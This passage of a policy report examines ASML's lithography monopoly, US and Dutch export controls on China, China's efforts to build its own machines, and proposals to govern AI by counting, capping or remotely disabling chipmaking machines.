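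Epoch finds that the gap in 2026 is due more to Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory than to lithography. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on them took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. About half of Huawei's chips that year use slower memory instead. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The gap therefore does not measure the effect of the EUV ban alone.

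The ban should matter more later. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte should grow from about three times Huawei's to nine times, partly because of transistor density. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Epoch expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 percent denser.

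Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking one layer of transistors on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. China can import much of the equipment for joining the layers. But Huawei does not plan to use the method in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers in 2028. Chipmakers can make 7 nm-class AI chips without EUV, but no one has found a way to match the best AI chips without it.

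### The machines China could still buy

A fab that relies on multi-patterning needs many DUV machines. Chinese fabs bought many of them, and their share of ASML's sales rose quickly, according to the company's annual results.

| Year | China's share of sales | ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €21.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €27.6 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €28.3 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €32.7 billion |
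| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% | €44–45 billion |

The figures for China's share up to 2025 cover machine sales only. ASML's forecast for 2026, reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), also includes servicing. Quarterly figures vary more than annual ones. TrendForce put China's share at 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 42 percent in the third.

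ASML attributes the surge to a backlog, saying it had "underserved" China before 2022 and then caught up, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. This is plausible, because chipmakers elsewhere were delaying orders in 2023, which left more machines for China. But Chinese fabs also had good reason to stockpile and months to do it, because the Netherlands announced its DUV controls in March 2023 and allowed some shipments under licence until the end of the year. The backlog and the stockpiling probably both contributed, and either way the machines are now in China.

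In October 2025, investigators for the US House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese customers had legally spent $38 billion in 2024 on chipmaking equipment from five large toolmakers, including ASML. This was 66 percent more than in 2022. The investigators singled out three buyers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the US Commerce Department put on its restricted list in December 2024 over suspected links to Huawei. Their purchases support the case for a rule covering all of China.

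Most of the equipment probably makes ordinary chips. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese contract chipmakers can fill their fabs and make money on older nodes, largely from Chinese customers, but still lag in lithography and at the leading edge. However, a fab can use the same immersion machine for car chips one year and 7 nm chips the next, if the machine's overlay is good enough. The controls of 2023 and 2024 therefore limited the growth of China's DUV capacity much less than the EUV ban limited its production of the most advanced chips.

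The restrictions have also cost ASML little so far. In October 2025, Fouquet predicted a large fall in sales to China (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip 'signficantly' in 2026*, 2025). But the fall looks modest, because China's share, a fifth of €44–45 billion, is about €9 billion, compared with €10.2 billion in 2024 and €7.3 billion in 2023. That share has dropped mainly because sales elsewhere have grown fast.

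The AI boom has more than made up the difference. ASML earned a record profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Its customers expect shortages until at least 2028, according to the Chinese financial report *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高* (金融界, 2026). As long as ASML cannot make enough machines, it can sell many of those it withholds from China to other customers. That may not last. The company has certainly lost EUV sales to China since 2019, though nobody knows how many, and the MATCH Act would put much more of its Chinese revenue at risk, including income from servicing.

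### What would happen without servicing

Lithography machines need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes engineers who work full-time at the fabs, calibrating the machines and replacing worn parts. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to do this work in China's advanced fabs, but ASML is. Some experts believe that without servicing, the machines would all be unusable within a year. If they are right, a ban on servicing could undo much of the benefit of China's stockpiling.

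Fouquet disputed this at a public event in November 2026. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports him saying that if ASML left, someone else would immediately service the machines under another brand, and ASML would simply lose control of them. He said this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment, and the fabs were still running.

If ASML left China, the fabs there could probably replace most of its field engineers. ChinaTalk reports that ASML recruits these engineers locally, and that toolmakers commonly use subcontractors as well. Most of these people would stay, and the fabs could hire them at higher pay. A few specialised jobs need engineers from the Netherlands or elsewhere, and Chinese engineers would have to learn to do those.

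Spare parts would be harder to replace. The laser that provides the light in a DUV machine wears out, and the established suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether the MATCH Act would let them keep delivering. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might provide a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of other parts. Lenses and wafer stages would be much harder to copy. The experience of other toolmakers is only partly reassuring for the fabs, because Chinese companies can make etching and deposition equipment close to what advanced chips require and so are better placed to replace parts for those machines than for ASML's.

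A gradual decline seems more likely than a sudden stop. Fabs could stockpile parts while Congress debated the bill and until its deadline for allies passed. Later they could take parts from some machines to keep others running. Production of the most advanced chips would suffer first, because multi-patterning tolerates little drift in a machine's alignment. A servicing ban might therefore reduce the output of AI chips well before it stopped fabs from making simpler ones.

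Fouquet's point about control deserves some weight because ASML's engineers can see where a machine is and whether it is running. This could help officials detect diversion if ASML tells them. The company also has money at stake, as its service business brought in €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, two-thirds more than a year before, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026).

### Chinese lithography machines

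*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion machines in small numbers. According to 虎嗅网, rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough that month drove down equipment makers' shares. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives planned output as five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

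The machines may also not be entirely Chinese. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the leading model uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, helped develop the model, and SMIC and Huawei are testing it. If the report is correct, someone obtained the lenses by another route. To produce the machines in quantity, China would need either a steady supply of the lenses or its own replacement, and they are among the hardest parts to make.

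China is much further behind in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year using parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even with Zeiss's mirrors, ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes in 2006 to chips in phones.

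In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt EUV light source. The company says 90 percent of the source is Chinese-made, but mass production is still three to five years away, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. If speed rose in proportion to power, a machine with this source would print seven or eight wafers an hour, compared with 125 for ASML's machine with a 250-watt source.

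The experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China announces EUV progress partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. He says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese industry group, is more optimistic and told Zhang that China's lithography industry would become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Both forecasts could be right if the improvement comes in DUV.

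ASML has also had trade secrets stolen. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a company founded by former ASML employees, had taken software that helps chipmakers correct the patterns on their masks. A court awarded ASML $845 million the next year, but XTAL was already bankrupt. ASML later warned that Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company with ties to XTAL, might be selling products that infringed its rights. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken confidential data about its technology. In a separate case in 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia. Stolen files can save a competitor years of work on software or design, but they can't replace the skill needed to polish a mirror or keep a light source stable, for which the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen are probably more useful.

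China was trying to build its own chipmaking machines long before the controls, which weakens ASML's warning that tighter controls would speed up the effort. SMEE dates from 2002, and by 2008 the government had a national programme for chipmaking equipment. A state institute in Changchun finished a research project on EUV in 2017, two years before ASML lost its licence to ship an EUV machine to China.

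The controls may have had more effect on the fabs. While a fab can buy from ASML, it has little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese machine. Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had made little progress and lacked drive, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Huawei, which lost access to TSMC in 2020, is now funding suppliers and pushing fabs to try their machines. Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst quoted by Stanciuc, considers this kind of coordination essential because a prototype is useless without suppliers and customers. A ban on all immersion machines would give every Chinese fab the same motive as Huawei. It would probably speed up Chinese DUV, where a machine already exists and mainly needs customers and better parts. It would do less for EUV, which China has had strong reason to pursue since 2019.

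## ASML in the case for governing AI through chips

So far, governments have used ASML's monopoly only to hold back China. Some researchers and campaigners want to use it more widely, such as to track who can make AI chips or to slow AI development everywhere. Their proposals belong to compute governance, which tries to steer AI by controlling or monitoring the computing hardware it needs. The case for them depends on how tightly the supply of ASML's machines limits the supply of AI chips, and on whether the governments involved would want to limit chip supply.

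### Where the idea came from

The underlying theory comes from *Weaponised interdependence*, in which Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against other states. The state can gather information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). It also needs laws and institutions that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Their main cases were the internet and SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions. They mentioned supply chains only in passing, and ASML did not feature in their cases.

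ASML nevertheless fits the theory fairly well. The Dutch government has legal authority over the company, the United States has influence through the American parts in its machines, and ASML's engineers know where the machines are. But control over ASML works slowly and mainly affects future production, because a fab that cannot buy another machine still has the ones it bought before. A bank that loses access to SWIFT, by contrast, is affected within days.

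Saif Khan and his colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument about chips at about the same time. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified lithography as a key constraint on China's production of advanced chips. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced fabs without American, Japanese and Dutch equipment.

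Khan (2021) turned this into a detailed plan in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. The paper called EUV and immersion DUV machines China's most important chokepoints and considered restricting lithography alone, which would need only Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The restriction would also be precise, because each type of lithography machine suits particular nodes, and a fab without the right one would have no use for the accompanying equipment. But the Dutch might refuse, and China could concentrate its subsidies on lithography. Khan expected China to need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine.

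The plan was meant to keep China dependent on imported chips. The United States and its allies would sell chips freely to civilian buyers in China but withhold them from the military and surveillance projects. Policy went further in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China, which gave Chinese fabs a stronger reason to make their own. Khan also thought that a ban confined to the 5 nm node and below, roughly what banning EUV alone amounts to, would have a limited effect. The leading fabs have since moved on to 3 nm and 2 nm, so the same ban now leaves China further behind.

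The historian Chris Miller brought the subject to a much larger audience with *Chip War* (2022). Miller argues that military and economic power now depends on chips, and that making them depends on a few companies that no country can easily replace. ASML is one of his main examples. The book is mainly about rivalry between states, with AI as one of the things they compete over.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues address the risks of AI itself. They argue that governments can control computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms. Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide, their computing power is easy to measure, and a seller can withhold them from a buyer. They also point to the very concentrated supply chain, in which TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and depends on EUV machines that only ASML supplies. Most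 of the policies they discuss would apply to chips and data centres. ASML's monopoly indirectly supports these policies by making it hard for anyone to evade them with chips from a secret fab.

### Denying, counting and capping

Governments could use ASML's position to deny machines to a rival, count machines to estimate who can make how many chips, or cap the number of machines to slow AI everywhere. Only denial is official policy. Private analysts already use machine counts to estimate chip production capacity, but international monitoring and caps are still only proposals.

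Denial works only if the rival cannot build its own machines and the supplier countries stay united. The rival must also be unable to get enough computing power by smuggling chips or renting foreign data centres, which export controls on machines do not prevent. In 2026 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, called for stricter denial in *The Lithography Loophole*. The paper recommends judging machines by what they can produce, whatever the buyer declares, along with a presumption of denial for all of China and limits on ASML's servicing. AEI is concerned that SMIC's next process could let Huawei make nearly state-of-the-art AI chips at scale. Epoch AI's figures suggest that a shortage of memory would prevent this until at least 2028.

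Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten would also deny machines to some Western companies. In the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, they proposed that ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, shares their concerns but argues that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. The Netherlands would struggle to enforce such a rule alone, since the United States could retaliate by withholding parts. ASML seems to have no objection to Terafab as a customer. Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market* reports that Fouquet had been in contact with Musk about the project.

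Counting EUV machines is attractive because they are few, enormous and hard to move without ASML's help. ASML ships dozens a year, whereas Nvidia produces millions of AI chips. A count of machines gives an upper limit on the chips a country can make with EUV, but does not show which chips its fabs made or who bought them. To track this, Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry to which makers and sellers of AI chips would report every transfer. Instruments on the manufacturing equipment could help reveal chips that a fab had failed to register. Counting only EUV machines would also miss Huawei's processors, which SMIC makes without EUV.

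The most ambitious monitoring proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would limit the size of AI training runs and check compliance by tracking chips. Under the plan in MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would lead, and the treaty would rely on the bottlenecks at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. MIRI researchers argue that a coalition controlling advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could enforce a halt even if some countries stayed out. MIRI acknowledges in the proposal that the political will is missing and that advances in AI would make the treaty less effective.

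*AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why a treaty might treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. It points out that AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a fab can go on producing them for much longer. A country could therefore join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. So the draft presumes that member states may buy AI chips, but makes no such presumption for the equipment to manufacture them.

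A cap would have to bind every major country, or AI development would move to those outside it. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute quota", a legal limit on how much AI computing power the industry may produce each year. They expect it to raise prices, discourage investment in fabs and provoke opposition from chipmakers, without giving governments any say in who gets the chips. Alternatively, governments could buy most of the leading AI chips and release them gradually from a "compute reserve". This would be expensive and give great power to whoever ran it, and the chips would lose value in storage. If tracking chips proved impossible, the draft treaty's fallback would be to ban new AI chips altogether.

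Capping ASML's machines would be a cruder way to achieve the same thing, because fabs also use them to make chips for phones and laptops. AI accounted for only 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV exposures in 2025, according to *The Binding Constraint* (2026), a study by the energy-data company Enverus Intelligence Research. Under a cap, AI companies could outbid other buyers and keep expanding for some time. Phones would probably become scarcer or more expensive before AI development slowed much.

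The machines already in fabs would also keep working. A cap on new ones would limit growth, but chip designers would still get more computing from each wafer over time, and ASML can increase each machine's speed. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that Intel, Samsung and TSMC have agreed on a technical change that could raise chip output on High-NA machines by 40 percent. Any limit based on the number of machines would need regular revision to account for such improvements.

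### How many chips the machines can make

The output of an EUV machine depends on how many wafers it exposes per hour, how much of the time it is running, and how many exposures each wafer needs. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast interview in March 2026 that a 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* puts the speed of a machine at 230 wafers an hour. A slightly more cautious calculation, with 200 wafers an hour and 80 percent availability, gives:

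200 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ÷ 20 = about 70,000 finished wafers a year

At this rate, the 65 or so standard EUV machines that ASML can build in 2026 could together process about 4.6 million wafers a year. ASML plans to build about 30 percent more machines in 2027 and may add another 30 percent in 2028.

Patel estimates how many EUV machines are needed to make the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems. The 3 nm chips require about 55,000 wafers, or 1.1 million EUV exposures. The 5 nm chips and the memory bring the total to about 2 million exposures. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which gives about 590,000 exposures a year. Making a gigawatt of new AI chips each year would then occupy about 3.5 machines. At 200 wafers an hour and 80 percent availability, it would occupy 1.4.

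| Year | New standard EUV machines | 3 nm wafers they could process per year | AI chips per year, at Patel's speed | AI chips per year, at 200 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 4.6 million | 19 GW | 46 GW |
| 2027 | about 85 | 5.9 million | 24 GW | 59 GW |
| 2028 | about 110 | 7.7 million | 31 GW | 77 GW |

The last two columns assume that the new machines make only AI chips and their memory, so the figures are upper limits. The difference between the columns probably comes from the amount of light each exposure needs. Manufacturers quote speeds for a standard dose of light, but fabs often use more on the finest layers to avoid defects, which slows the machine. Anyone using machine counts to verify a treaty would need actual production data from the fabs, or the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

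Published forecasts differ just as widely. Patel expects about 700 EUV machines to be in use by the end of the decade, up from 250 to 300 in early 2026. If all of them made only AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year. Enverus Intelligence Research expects AI chips to account for about 30 percent of EUV exposures in 2030, which would be 60 gigawatts on Patel's figures. Enverus's central forecast for that year is 25 gigawatts, with a range of 18 to 35, although it may define a gigawatt differently.

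Enverus identifies advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory, as the main near-term bottleneck. Patel expects other parts of the chip supply chain to hold back AI first, and ASML to become the main constraint by 2028 or 2029. In October 2026 ASML said its planned supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If packaging or memory is a tighter limit than EUV, capping EUV machines would have little immediate effect.

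ASML's own production limit is less rigid than it looked a few months ago. In March Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. JPMorgan analysts have since reported that the company is looking at ways to build more than 110 in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* describes how ASML is shortening its tests and converting clean-room research space to production. Cost is unlikely to stop the expansion. Patel estimates that the 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion.

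New machines increase the supply of chips only after a long delay. A customer waits over a year for delivery, and engineers then spend many months reassembling and testing the machine. The fab around it takes two to three years to build, so the chipmaker has to start construction well before the machine arrives. Each wafer then takes months to pass through the fab, and the finished chips still need packaging. Most machines that ASML ships in 2026 will therefore add little to the supply of AI chips until 2027 or later. A cap on shipments would take just as long to slow the growth of that supply.

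### Disabling machines remotely

In May 2024, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources in reporting that ASML and TSMC had a way to disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Both companies declined to comment. According to TechCentral's version of the story, ASML can force a shutdown remotely as part of its regular servicing and updates. The Bangkok Post's version, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, says ASML assured Dutch officials of this when they asked about the threat. The companies have not explained how the shutdown works, so it is unclear whether an occupying force could block it by disconnecting the machines, or reverse it later.

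The remote switch may add little, because the machines would soon stop anyway. Evertiq's *ASML: we can disable our machines remotely* notes that they need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay during an invasion. Disabling the machines immediately would keep China from using them in the first days or weeks and make the fabs less valuable to capture. China would still have its own DUV machines and all the AI chips it had already bought. The rest of the world would lose its main source of new AI chips, though a war would probably cut off that supply regardless.

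*Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, cites these switches to argue that a pause button for AI already exists "in some important ways". This reads too much into the Bloomberg report, which described a plan in case of war in Taiwan. To pause AI, ASML would have to shut down fabs in friendly countries, which would also stop them making phone and computer chips. AI companies could still train models on the chips already in their data centres. A long shutdown would eventually restrict AI, but it would be a very poor way to stop a particular model that a government considered dangerous.

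### ASML's stake in AI growth

Any plan to limit AI through ASML would have to overcome strong financial interests. At its investor day in November 2024, ASML presented scenarios for 2030 with annual sales between €44 billion and €60 billion. Thanks to the AI boom, it now expects to reach the bottom of that range in 2026. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, and in September 2026 ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, as Xinhua reports.

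A cap on machines might not ruin ASML, because it could charge more for each one. Patel says ASML has never raised its prices by more than the improvement in its machines, so it probably has room to raise them more. But the company would have to give up most of its planned growth, and its suppliers and the Eindhoven region would lose business. The Dutch government, which is paying to help that region grow, would have little reason to agree to a cap. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea also earn a great deal from AI chips.

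In September 2025 ASML also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French company that builds large language models, and received about 11 percent of the shares. ASML said it would use Mistral's models in its products, research and operations. Supporters of the deal also said it would help European sovereignty, because a large European shareholder would make Mistral less likely to fall under American control, and European governments and companies would have an alternative to American AI. But this independence would be limited, because Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips.

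The investment is small compared with ASML's machine business, which made almost four times as much in profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Selling machines gives the company a much stronger reason to favour AI growth than owning part of Mistral does. In the Reuters interview, Fouquet also said that the EU should ease its AI rules to keep pace with the United States and Asia.
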